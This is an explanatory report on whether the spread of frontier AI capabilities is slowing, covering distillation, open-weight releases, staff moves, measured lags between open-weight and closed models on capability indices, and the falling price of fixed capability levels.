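# Signals that the diffusion of frontier AI capabilities is slowing

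## How AI capabilities spread, and what a warning signal must show

The diffusion of an AI capability is its spread from the developer that first had it to other developers and users. New capabilities usually appear first in a frontier model, one at or near the highest capability reached anywhere at that date, and only a few companies build those. Other companies match them later, prices fall, and versions appear that anyone can download. The best-documented early case is GPT-3, the text-generating model that OpenAI published in May 2020. Ben Cottier's *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, a set of Rethink Priorities case studies with evidence to late 2022, found that DeepMind had a better model seven months later, and that it took 23 months before outside researchers could obtain the parameters of an equally good model, Meta's OPT-175B.

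A model's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. An open-weight model is one whose weights others can download and run, regardless of its licence. People can use a closed model only through a service run by its developer or a partner. "Open-weight" is a narrower term than "open source". *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) points out that most open-weight releases leave out the training data and pipeline. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot take back weights that others have downloaded.

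### What goes into a model

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). GPT-3 took about 3 × 10²³ FLOP. GPT-4, released three years later, was the first model to pass 10²⁵ FLOP. Compute requires chips, electricity and money, and Cottier found that access to it was the main obstacle to building a model like GPT-3.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples, mostly text, and the model learns to predict them. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 experts, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. It produces a base model that has broad knowledge but is still unrefined.

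Reinforcement learning (RL) comes afterwards. The model attempts tasks, and training adjusts it based on how each attempt scores. The score can come from human preferences or, in mathematics and programming, from an automatic check of the answer. A developer therefore needs many tasks and reliable ways to grade the attempts, as well as compute.

A reasoning trace is the text a model writes while working towards an answer. Since 2024 developers have used RL to train models to write longer and better traces. These take more computation to run and bring large gains in mathematics, coding and science. A trace is also useful to a competitor because it shows the steps as well as the answer.

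Distillation is the training of one model on the outputs of another, with or without permission. The Chinese company DeepSeek did this openly with its own reasoning model, R1. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company generated 800,000 samples with R1 and trained smaller open models from Alibaba and Meta on them. One of these student models, with 32 billion parameters, scored 72.6% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) recounts that the model DeepSeek had trained by large-scale reinforcement learning for comparison reached 47.0%. Distillation worked better for a small model here, but it requires a teacher that already has the ability.

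### The routes out of the first developer

Sometimes a capability spreads without copying because developers discover it separately. On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. Cottier calls this multiple discovery in *Background for "Understanding the diffusion of large language models"*, and adds that the two discoverers have probably drawn on the same earlier work. Rediscovery is also easier for someone who knows it is possible, which *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from the AI research group Epoch AI, compares to the four-minute mile. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several developers followed within months, some using several times less training compute. A small academic team came close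 to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months and from limited public information. In the GPT-3 cases, too, publicity about what the model could do accelerated the spread more than any other factor.

Published research spreads the method itself, but developers now disclose less. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, point out that OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but included almost none of this information in its 2023 report on GPT-4. Cottier estimates that OpenAI delayed publishing the GPT-3 paper by four months and that DeepMind delayed the paper on its rival model by nine. He thinks both delays slowed the spread significantly, but he doesn't estimate by how much.

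As AI companies publish less, more of the knowledge spreads through researchers who change jobs. In June 2026 Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer architecture, left Google DeepMind for OpenAI, and two days later John Jumper, who shared a Nobel Prize for AlphaFold, said he was leaving for Anthropic. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) notes that such researchers bring judgement about which ideas to pursue and experience of running enormous experiments, which can't be found in the papers or the code. Economists who study engineers changing employers call this "learning by hiring", and *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (2026) applies their research to AI. Confidentiality agreements can protect a particular secret, but *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) argues that they do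 not stop general know-how from spreading. However, both of the June moves were between frontier companies, and Epoch AI points out that researchers leave poorer laboratories for richer ones as well as the reverse. Hiring may therefore narrow the gaps between the leading companies without doing much to help others catch up.

Distillation requires only a model's outputs, so it works on closed models too. How much it helps depends on how far behind the copier is. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI guesses, on evidence it describes as patchy, that distillation reduces the compute a follower needs several-fold. That would narrow a tenfold gap but not close it. Making the student model smaller also reduces its ability. The 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek's student scored only 28.9% on the AIME test.

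Releasing a model's weights transfers the finished model and ends the developer's control over every copy. A company that hosts its own model can watch for abuse, limit use, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes how the company loses each of these powers once someone has downloaded the weights. Not everyone can run the largest open-weight models, however, because serving them takes substantial compute and technical skill.

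Most people get access to a new capability through a paid or free service. They send requests to a model that runs on the developer's computers, and the weights stay on those computers. Each fall in price brings in users who could not afford the capability before.

A leader can stay ahead while all of this goes on. Pilz and colleagues show why with a simple model. Let *i* be the money a developer invests in training compute. Hardware price performance, *f*ₕ, converts dollars into operations, and algorithmic efficiency, *f*ₐ, converts operations into performance *p*:

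*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve with time, which has two effects. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on the ImageNet test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that a given budget buys more performance. Old capabilities therefore spread to more developers while the leader, which has the largest budget, moves on to new ones. Followers catch up only where performance hits a ceiling, as it did long ago in reading handwritten digits. This simple model assumes constant budgets and equal access to every improvement. Once leaders raise their spending faster than others and keep their algorithms secret, their lead grows.

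### Three things that "diffusion" can mean

A capability can spread in the sense that others can use it, run it without asking permission, or build it. For GPT-3 and similar models, these groups were very different. Customers could pay to use GPT-3 through OpenAI's service with almost no technical skill. By late 2022, after the release of OPT-175B and a similar open model called BLOOM, Cottier estimated that hundreds to thousands of people had the resources and talent to run such a model themselves. Only companies with more than $10 million in capital and a research arm, sometimes with a university or state partner, were building them. Generating 150 million English words cost about $4,000 through OpenAI's service and $240 in compute on one's own copy of BLOOM, but running BLOOM this way also required three months of work by a very good computer science graduate.

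The routes spread capabilities in different senses. A service only lets others use the model, while released weights let them run it themselves. Papers, staff moves and rediscovery help others build models if they have the compute. Distillation falls between these, because the copier gets a model it controls but cannot produce the next advance by distilling.

Whether the diffusion of DeepSeek's models slowed in August 2026 depends on which sense of diffusion is meant. On 16 August the company raised the list price of its models' output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6, which Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) records as the first such rise for an open model. This made use more expensive for customers of DeepSeek's own service, but the loss to users was probably smaller than the price list suggests, because other companies can host open weights and undercut DeepSeek. The number of parties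 able to run the models without permission could only hold steady or grow, since new downloads add to it and the price rise does not affect copies already downloaded. Rivals' ability to build such models did not change, and none of the sixteen notable open releases that Mozilla examined came with the data recipe needed to recreate the model.

### Why people watch for a slowdown

One worry is that a lasting lead concentrates power. If only two or three companies have the most capable systems, everyone else depends on their prices, rules and judgement. Tse and colleagues list countering this concentration among the main benefits of open weights, along with letting communities in poorer regions adapt models for themselves. A lead can also reinforce itself. Pilz and colleagues note that an early leader may gain economies of scale and locked-in customers that outlast its technical advantage, and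 Epoch AI expects frontier companies to use their best models to speed up their own research. On this view, a slowdown in diffusion is a warning that others are losing the chance to catch up.

The opposite worry, that a dangerous ability can reach many people soon after it first appears and before anyone has prepared, is older in AI policy. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) calls this "the proliferation problem" and draws a comparison with security researchers, who keep a software flaw quiet until the affected company can issue a fix. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), makes the same point about hacking skills. Open-weight models lagged by four to seven months in its mid-2026 tests, and it describes that lag as "preparation time" for defenders. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safeguards, and weights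 can't be recalled after release.

Both groups can be right, because the same six-month delay gives a hospital time to repair its systems and a dominant company time to entrench itself. The value of a delay also depends on the capability. Extra time helps where defenders can use it to find and fix flaws, but helps much less where attack is inherently easier than defence, as Pilz and colleagues suspect is true of parts of biotechnology. Cottier preferred to hold back the research products most likely to do harm and spread the beneficial ones faster. That approach, like any policy based on either group's worry, requires knowing which routes capabilities can spread through.

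### Five tests for a signal

Many events look like signs of a slowdown, such as a company keeping its weights private, a price increase, or a government restricting chips. Five tests help in judging how strong the evidence from each event is.

The most basic requirement is that a sign contributes to slower spread rather than merely accompanying it. The gap between leader and follower can widen because the leader has doubled its budget, even though copying is as fast as before. To show that an obstacle is slowing diffusion, we need evidence that followers would have reached the capability sooner without it, and that it hinders them more than it hinders the leader. If training becomes twice as hard for everyone, a tenfold gap stays tenfold. Such counterfactuals are hard to estimate even in hindsight. Cottier estimated that without the published papers on GPT-3 and on the benefits of scale,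 another developer would have needed six months to find either result, with a 90% interval of one to 18 months.

A leading signal appears before the spread slows, while other signs show a slowdown that has already happened. Followers have to work out a method and then train a model with it, and Epoch AI allows about three months for the training run alone. An obstacle that arises today will therefore not affect released models for at least about three months, so measured lags always show a slowdown late. Decisions and laws can be seen sooner, but someone may reverse them before they have any effect.

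A warning signal must also be visible to outsiders. Prices and downloads are public, but most information about training budgets, unreleased models and what new employees tell their colleagues is not. In the cryptography case, Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding their methods and exact discovery timelines, so outsiders cannot calculate how many weeks separated the two discoveries, which researchers studying diffusion would want to know.

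The fourth concern is false alarms, because companies often change course for profit. Meta's chief executive published an essay in favour of open models in July 2024, but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed one, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu went from closed to open after DeepSeek's success. The strength of a sign as evidence depends on how much more likely it is when diffusion is slowing than when it is not. In a hypothetical example, suppose the initial probability of a slowdown is 50%, and price rises occur in 60% of periods when diffusion is slowing. If they also occur in 50% of other periods, seeing one raises the probability of a slowdown to about 55%. If they occur in only 10% of other periods, seeing one raises it to about 86%.

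The last test is whether another route can substitute for the one that has closed. When OpenAI stopped describing its models in detail, knowledge still spread through hiring and parallel invention. But a substitute can be slower, more expensive or only partial. Distillation can transfer a good deal of reasoning ability, but Epoch AI, following the researcher Nathan Lambert, doubts that it can replace large-scale RL for a model that must reason well across many kinds of tasks. The answer also depends on which sense of diffusion is meant. For ordinary users, a cheap hosted service may fully make up for weights that a developer never releases, but it doesn't help a hospital that cannot let patient records leave the building.

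## Measuring how far open-weight models trail the frontier

The most direct evidence on whether diffusion is slowing is the distance between the best open-weight model and the best closed one, which can be measured as a time lag or a score gap. The time lag is how long ago closed models first reached the capability of today's best open-weight model. The score gap is the difference in measured capability between the best open-weight and closed models on the same date. On a chart of scores over time, the time lag is the horizontal distance between the two lines and the score gap is the vertical distance.

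The time lag and the score gap can give very different impressions. In mid-June 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI). According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026), it scored 51 on the Intelligence Index, a combined score from the testing company Artificial Analysis. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 had reached that level 3.4 months earlier, so the time lag was short. But Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had just come out with a score of 60, nine points higher.

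When the leader makes a leap like this, the score gap widens the same day. The time lag does not change at first, because closed models still first reached 51 on the same date. It grows later only if open-weight developers take longer than before to gain the extra nine points. The score gap therefore changes sooner, but it is harder to interpret, because a leap by the leader does not show that copying has become more difficult, and nine points on an index have no fixed meaning outside that index.

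### Epoch AI's daily comparison

In May 2026, Epoch AI measured both distances on its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks) into a single scale of model capability. GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, scores 158. The calculation covers every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026.

For each day, the researchers took the open-weight model with the highest ECI score among those already available. They then found the most recent date on which the leading frontier model was not significantly better than this one. The lag for that day is the number of days since that date, and the published figure is the average lag over all the days.

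ECI scores are estimates, and a different mix of test results would have produced somewhat different scores. Epoch AI therefore defines "significantly better" using a bootstrap, a common way to estimate uncertainty. The researchers draw a new set of benchmark results at random from the real set, allowing repeats, and refit the whole index to give every model a new score. They repeat this many times, and if the open-weight model scores higher than the earlier leader in at least 5% of the refitted versions, they treat it as having caught up.

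Because both scores come from the same version, errors that the two models share mostly cancel out. If one draw pushes both scores up, the difference between them hardly changes.

The 5% rule favours open-weight models, since one could lose in 950 of 1,000 draws and still count as level. It also favours models with few test results, because their scores vary more between draws, so a trailing model wins more comparisons by luck. When Epoch AI instead required the open-weight model's main estimate to be higher than the closed model's, the average lag rose from four months to six.

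The two rules give different lags for Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI released on 20 April. Its ECI score was 151.6, compared with 153.5 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, available since 18 November 2025. Under the strict rule, K2.6 was therefore more than six months behind on 28 May. Under the 5% rule, it could count as level with Gemini 3 Pro, because the two scores are less than two points apart and the uncertainty range for K2.6 alone runs from 148 to 159. If it also counted as level with every other leader up to 5 February, when Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex appeared, its lag on 28 May would be a little under four months.

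The score gap is simpler to calculate. Epoch AI subtracted the best open-weight score from the best overall score on each day and averaged the differences. The average gap was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

### Whether the lag widened after 2025

In October 2025 Epoch AI reported that open-weight models had trailed the frontier by an average of three months since January 2023, with a score gap of 7 points. Its May 2026 analysis puts the lag at four months and describes the newer gap as slightly larger. Epoch AI calculated the two lags in different ways, so the increase may not mean that diffusion is slowing.

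The October figure is an average over score levels instead of days. For each ECI score that open-weight models had reached, the researchers measured how much earlier frontier models had reached it. The two averages agree if capability rises steadily but can differ if it rises in bursts, because a burst covers many score levels in very few days. The October method also leaves out levels that open-weight models had not yet reached, where a new slowdown would appear first.

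The periods are hardly comparable either. The earlier one lasted almost three years, and the later one five months. The earlier period included both very long and very short lags. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to match GPT-4, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B was level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Between the two periods, Epoch AI also re-estimated the index, and the score of OpenAI's o3 rose from 144 to 147 even though the model had not changed.

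Even if the methods had been identical, the difference would be too small to mean much. The October estimate was 3.5 months before rounding, with a 90% interval of 1.1 to 5.3 months, and the newer figure falls well inside that range. The older interval for the score gap was also wide, from 0 to 14 points. A fair test would apply the May method to the earlier years as well. Until someone does that, Epoch AI's two figures are not evidence that the lag has widened.

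### Why the lag rises between releases

The measured lag depends on the day it is measured. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) counted the days from the release of the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score to the release of each open-weight model's weights. When Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, the model matched a level that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 64 days earlier. On 3 December it was still the best open-weight model, and the lag had grown to 93 days because 29 more days had passed. The lag will grow by one day each day until a better open-weight model appears, and then it will drop suddenly.

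A chart of the lag over time therefore has a sawtooth shape. Suppose a new best open-weight model came out every 90 days and was always 64 days behind the frontier at release. The lag would climb from 64 to 154 days before each new release, averaging about 109. For the same pattern, a researcher who measures the lag only at release would correctly report two months, while one who averages over every day, as Epoch AI does, would correctly report three and a half.

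Comparing lags at the same point in the cycle is the fairest way to look for a trend. Raschka's figures for major releases are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in mid-2026 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro. These are a few selected models, but they show no sign of a growing lag. Amazon's Ergo, released on 1 December, was 175 days behind. It leads the American open-weight models but not the whole open-weight field, so its long lag is better evidence about American open-weight models than about open-weight models in general.

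A lag measured today also reflects past progress, and nobody can know yet how long open-weight developers will need to reach today's frontier. In the June example, the lag was 3.4 months just after Claude Fable 5 came out. On the index Raschka used, Kimi K3.1 Pro passed Fable 5's level in November, 148 days after Fable 5 set it, so open-weight developers took nearly five months to catch up, unless another open-weight model got there first.

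Cybersecurity shows how the date of a measurement can mislead. AISI tested GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, on 70 short hacking tasks, and it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which were four months older. AISI also used cyber ranges, simulated networks that a model must attack from beginning to end without help. On one range, which requires a chain of 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours, GLM-5.2 got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured lags of six to ten months for open-weight models from January to September 2025, so the lag had apparently narrowed.

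In October 2026, however, Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reported a longer lag on a cybersecurity version of the ECI. Mantell and Stewart (2026) give the underlying scores in *The Epoch Brief*. Z.ai's newer model, GLM-5.3, scored 160, between GPT-5.4 (March, 157) and GPT-5.5 (April, 162).

The lag's apparent widening after July, following an earlier narrowing, may only reflect a difference in counting. AISI counted from one release date to another, while Epoch AI counted back from October. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) discussed GLM-5.3 on 21 August, so the model was already out by then. On that day GPT-5.5 was about four months old and GPT-5.4 about five and a half. Counted AISI's way, GLM-5.3's lag therefore falls within the range that AISI found for GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

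The evidence on both sides is also limited in places. AISI gives less weight to its cyber ranges than to its short tasks because it has fewer ranges. It can't tell whether a model that stalls on a range lacks hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Mantell and Stewart warn that some ECI cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

In July, AISI could not say whether open-weight models would soon match Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two closed models from April that had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever observed. By mid-October, almost six months after those jumps, GLM-5.3 still scored below both. The leading closed models had by then reached 171 points, 11 more than GLM-5.3.

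### Public and private tests

DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model from April 2026, was either two or eight months behind the frontier, depending on who chose the tests. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, it was about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that evaluates AI models, tested it on nine benchmarks that CAISI had committed to in advance and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old.

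CAISI adapted its method from item response theory, which psychologists developed to compare students who sit exams. Each model *i* has an ability *θ*ᵢ and each task *j* has a difficulty *δ*ⱼ. The probability that the model solves the task is

*p*ᵢⱼ = *σ*(*θ*ᵢ − *δ*ⱼ)

where *σ* is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty solves it half the time. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the record of successes and failures, and then compares the new model's ability with those of earlier ones.

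This formula works with any set of tasks, so the result depends heavily on which ones are included. Two of the nine benchmarks were not public. On PortBench, which requires a model to rewrite a program in a different programming language, V4 scored 44%, against 60% for Opus 4.6 and 78% for GPT-5.5. On the semi-private part of ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, V4 scored 46%, against 63% for Opus 4.6 and 79% for GPT-5.5. V4 looked much stronger on the public tests, where it came within a point of Opus 4.6 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and beat it on all three mathematics benchmarks. CAISI gives equal weight to each of five subject areas, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only benchmark in abstract reasoning, so it counted for as much as the three mathematics benchmarks together.

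One reason for the difference is that developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Cloutier and colleagues describe how a developer can build many RL training tasks that closely resemble those in a public test, which raises the score faster than the general skill the test is supposed to measure. Epoch AI suspects that open-weight developers do this more aggressively than closed ones. It says its four-month figure may be too low because open-weight models do worse on private benchmarks and because leading companies hold back some of their strongest models.

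Tuning probably doesn't fully explain the long lag on private tests. Some of it may arise because those tests are harder. Most recent models score above 90% on the public mathematics tests, which leaves little room for a gap to appear. CAISI's set of 285 hacking challenges is also public but much harder. CAISI estimated V4's score on it at 32% from a subset of the tasks, against 46% for Opus 4.6 and 71% for GPT-5.5.

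The same split appears across a wider set of 17 benchmarks. By mid-2026, open-weight models trailed by roughly 8 to 10 months on the private ones and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The lag on both kinds was shortest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since. This is the best evidence in the lag data that the gap is widening, because it compares results on the same kind of benchmark over time and the two sets share no tests. One weakness is that private testers often use outside hosting companies to keep their questions from the model's developer, and a faulty installation there can lower an open-weight model's score.

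CAISI's later work shows how easily a change of tests can look like progress. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026) put that model level overall with GPT-5.2, which was six months older. That lag is two months shorter than V4's, but the July tests did not include abstract reasoning, one of V4's weakest areas. On PortBench, which was in both sets of tests, GLM-5.2 scored 42%, no better than V4. Small choices in the set-up also affect scores. CAISI ran the mathematics tests with a special prompt from Z.ai, and without it the scores were 5 to 10% lower.

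The lag may be longer for practical work than any benchmark suggests. Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks taken from its own staff's work, such as designing graphics and writing short research articles. None of the models could reliably meet its standards, but Mantell and Stewart report that the closed frontier models did best on well-defined tasks like coding and data analysis, while the open-weight models struggled even with those. Kimi K3 may outscore Claude Fable 5 on the benchmarks that Cloutier and colleagues chose, but they still prefer Fable 5 for their daily work, partly because Anthropic has built better products around it.

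### The choice of index

Lags also differ from one skill to another. Epoch AI's research page *Open-weight models* includes a September 2026 test of reasoning about photographs of IKEA furniture during assembly, on which open-weight models were about seven months behind. An index that heavily weights visual reasoning will therefore show a longer lag than one built mostly from coding tasks. The table lists the main measurements from 2026 and the point to which each lag is measured.

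| Source and month | What the tests cover | How the lag is counted | Time lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May | Many benchmarks combined | Average over every day from January to May | 4 months, or 6 under the strict rule |
| CAISI, May | Five areas, with some non-public tests | At release of DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 months |
| *How far behind is open-source AI?*, June | Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index | At release of GLM-5.2 | 3.4 months |
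| AISI, July | Hacking | At release of each model | 4 to 7 months |
| CAISI, July | Four areas, with one non-public test | At release of GLM-5.2 | 6 months |
| Epoch AI, September | Furniture assembly | Not specified | 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | Back from October | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | Artificial Analysis Progress Index | At release of Kimi K3.1 Pro, then on 3 December | 64 days, then 93 |

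Cloutier and colleagues argue that no fixed set of tests can compare models over several years, because developers eventually master every benchmark and it stops separating good models from better ones. They divide the history of language models into eras of early scaling, reasoning and agents, use different benchmarks for each, and measure how long open-weight models took to match the era's first closed model. An updated version of DeepSeek-R1 matched OpenAI's o1-preview after 8.5 months, and Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 after 4.8 months. They conclude that the catch-up time halves with each era.

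This result depends on which model marks the start of the agent era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because it was the first model that people found reliable for agent work. GPT-5.2 came out less than three weeks later and scored higher on the same benchmarks, and GLM-5.2 took six months to pass GPT-5.2. If the era starts with GPT-5.2, the catch-up time fell from 8.5 months to 6, which is less than a halving. With only three eras, one such choice can create or remove the trend.

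Relying on one index over time can be just as misleading. In *Prediction* (June 2026), Dborin plotted the time lag between open-weight and frontier models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The lag had been shrinking since the summer of 2024, and a straight line through the data reached zero on about 3 December 2026. Dborin presented this date partly as a joke and then showed why it was doubtful. When he repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks, the average lag was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period. In coding, open-weight models had gone from 15 months behind to one or two, but on most of the other benchmarks their lag had increased moderately.

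Raschka happened to measure the lag on 3 December itself. It was 93 days, and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 337 against 368 for the leader, Claude Fable 5.2. The two authors used different indices. Artificial Analysis changes the tests in its Intelligence Index from version to version, and Raschka chose its Progress Index because it keeps a common scale over time. His figure therefore doesn't test the prediction exactly, but the prediction clearly failed on his index.

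The straight-line trend was also doubtful in advance, because copying can shorten a lag but can't eliminate it. The last few months of lag should therefore be the hardest to remove.

### What a month of lag is worth

A lag that stays the same in months can hide a growing difference in ability. One way to see this is with time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task that it completes half the time, with length measured by how long a skilled human would need. Suppose that the frontier's time horizon doubles every *D* months and that open-weight models are *L* months behind. The frontier's horizon is then longer than theirs by a factor of

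*R* = 2^(*L*/*D*)

If models' time horizon doubles every seven months, a model four months behind has a horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(4/7), or about 1.5. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months on tasks that mostly involve software, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. At that rate the factor is about 2.2. The best public models they tested had a horizon of up to 27 hours. An open-weight model four months behind would have a horizon of about 18 hours at the slower pace and about 12.5 hours at the faster one.

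Whether this counts as slower diffusion depends on whether diffusion is measured by the time lag or by the gap in capability. Each capability still reaches open-weight users four months after it first appears, so the spread has not slowed. But at any given moment, those users lack more of what closed models can do than before.

Mozilla used METR's data to estimate separate trends for open and closed models. It puts the lag at about 4.4 months, with time horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. When two groups improve at different rates, the lag between them changes steadily. Call the doubling times *D*ₒ for open models and *D*꜀ for closed ones. In one month, open models make an advance that took closed models *D*꜀/*D*ₒ months. The point on the closed record that they match moves forward by that amount while the calendar moves forward by one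 month, so the lag changes each month by

1 − *D*꜀/*D*ₒ

In Mozilla's figures, closed models double every 5.5 months and open ones every 3.9, so the lag changes by 1 − 5.5/3.9, which means it shrinks by about 0.41 months every month. If the two figures were swapped, the lag would grow by 1 − 3.9/5.5, or about 0.29 months every month, which adds up to about three and a half months over a year.

Whether open-weight models were catching up depends on which doubling time belongs to which group, and Mozilla's labels are consistent with its other numbers. It equates the 4.4-month lag with a 1.74-fold difference in task length. The formula for *R* gives 1.74 if closed models double every 5.5 months, and 2.19 if they double every 3.9. On Mozilla's estimate, therefore, open-weight models were catching up.

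METR's newer figure casts doubt on that. If frontier time horizons double every 3.6 months and those of open models every 3.9 months, the lag would grow by about 0.08 months every month. The two doubling times come from different sets of tasks, so this is only a rough check. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans, and found that the time horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, while the doubling times changed by less than 10%. An error that affects every model's horizon equally would not change the lag, because it cancels out when models are compared. But lengthening METR's 3.6-month doubling time by just over 8% would be enough to make the lag shrink instead of grow.

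## The falling price of a fixed level of capability

A capability can spread even when no second developer matches it, because the price of using it falls. Time lags between open-weight and closed models don't measure this spread. Researchers track it by following the price of a fixed level of capability.

Most AI services charge by the token, a piece of text that averages about three-quarters of an English word. They set one price for the tokens a customer sends and another for those the model writes, including its reasoning trace. To find the price of a capability, researchers fix a benchmark score, look for the cheapest model that reaches it at each date, and calculate what that model costs to run on the test. The cost of one question is

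*c* = *p*ᵢ*n*ᵢ + *p*ₒ*n*ₒ

where *n*ᵢ and *n*ₒ are the numbers of input and output tokens and *p*ᵢ and *p*ₒ are their prices. The cheapest model changes over time, so this cost can collapse even if no company ever cuts the price of an existing model.

### Epoch AI's estimates

*AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) reports Epoch AI's results for five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess. Over three years, the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% per quarter, or 13-fold a year. In January 2025, a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, for an average of 30 cents a question. Just under 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

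That is a 725-fold drop. At the average rate of 13-fold a year, the price would have fallen only about 47-fold in 18 months. Costs fell more slowly in games (7- to 10-fold a year) than in mathematics (16- to 19-fold).

The price of a capability falls fastest when the capability is new. When a model first reaches a given score, the price of that score falls at a rate of 75-fold a year, but two years later the rate is only 4.7-fold. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new capability before competition and better technology bring the price down. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern in *The Price of Progress* when they grouped models by GPQA Diamond score. Prices fell 31-fold a year in the highest-scoring group and 1.7-fold in the lowest.

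Epoch AI's earlier study, *LLM inference prices have fallen rapidly but unequally across tasks* (Adamczewski, 2025), compared prices per token and found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year across six benchmarks. GPT-4 scored 33% on GPQA Diamond in March 2023 and cost $37.50 per million tokens. By May 2024 Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash beat that score for $0.13, and in December Microsoft's Phi 4 did so for $0.12. Epoch AI describes this as a fall of 40-fold a year, but nearly all of it came in the first 14 months.

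The fastest price declines come from even shorter periods. For the score that GPT-4o set on the same test, the data cover only four models over seven months, with prices falling from $7.50 to $0.12. Extrapolating their trend to a full year gives a nearly 900-fold decline. Epoch AI itself doubted that the fastest declines would last.

### Cost per task and cost per token

A price per token can be misleading because models differ in how many tokens they use to answer the same question. Suppose a model costs $10 per million output tokens and answers a question in 1,000 tokens, so the answer costs one cent. A reasoning model costs $2 per million but uses 20,000 tokens to reach an equally good answer, which costs four cents. The price per token is 80% lower, but the answer costs four times as much. If a later model also costs $2 per million but needs only 2,000 tokens, the cost of the answer falls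 tenfold, to 0.4 cents, with no change in the price per token.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the cost of running each model on a benchmark by multiplying the number of tokens it used by the lowest price per token any provider charged at the time. From April 2024 to November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score in science and mathematics fell 5- to 10-fold a year. They give three reasons why this decline is slower than the one Epoch AI reported in 2025: they counted the extra tokens that reasoning models use, they left out the market's earliest years, and they had almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

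Other measures give very different rates. CatalystNeuro's August 2026 post, *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x*, uses Artificial Analysis data on cost per task and estimates that the price of a given level of capability fell to a thirtieth in a year. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found that token prices halved every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones.

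*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measured list prices across the whole market for text and code models instead of following the cheapest model. After adjusting for capability, Zhu found that the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026, with a 95% interval of 10% to 59%. Existing models became only about 7% cheaper each year. The rest of the decline came from new models that offered more capability at a similar price.

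| Source | What the price buys | Period | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamczewski | Tokens from the cheapest model at a given score | 2021 to early 2025 | 9- to 900-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | A benchmark run at a given score | April 2024 to November 2025 | 5- to 10-fold |
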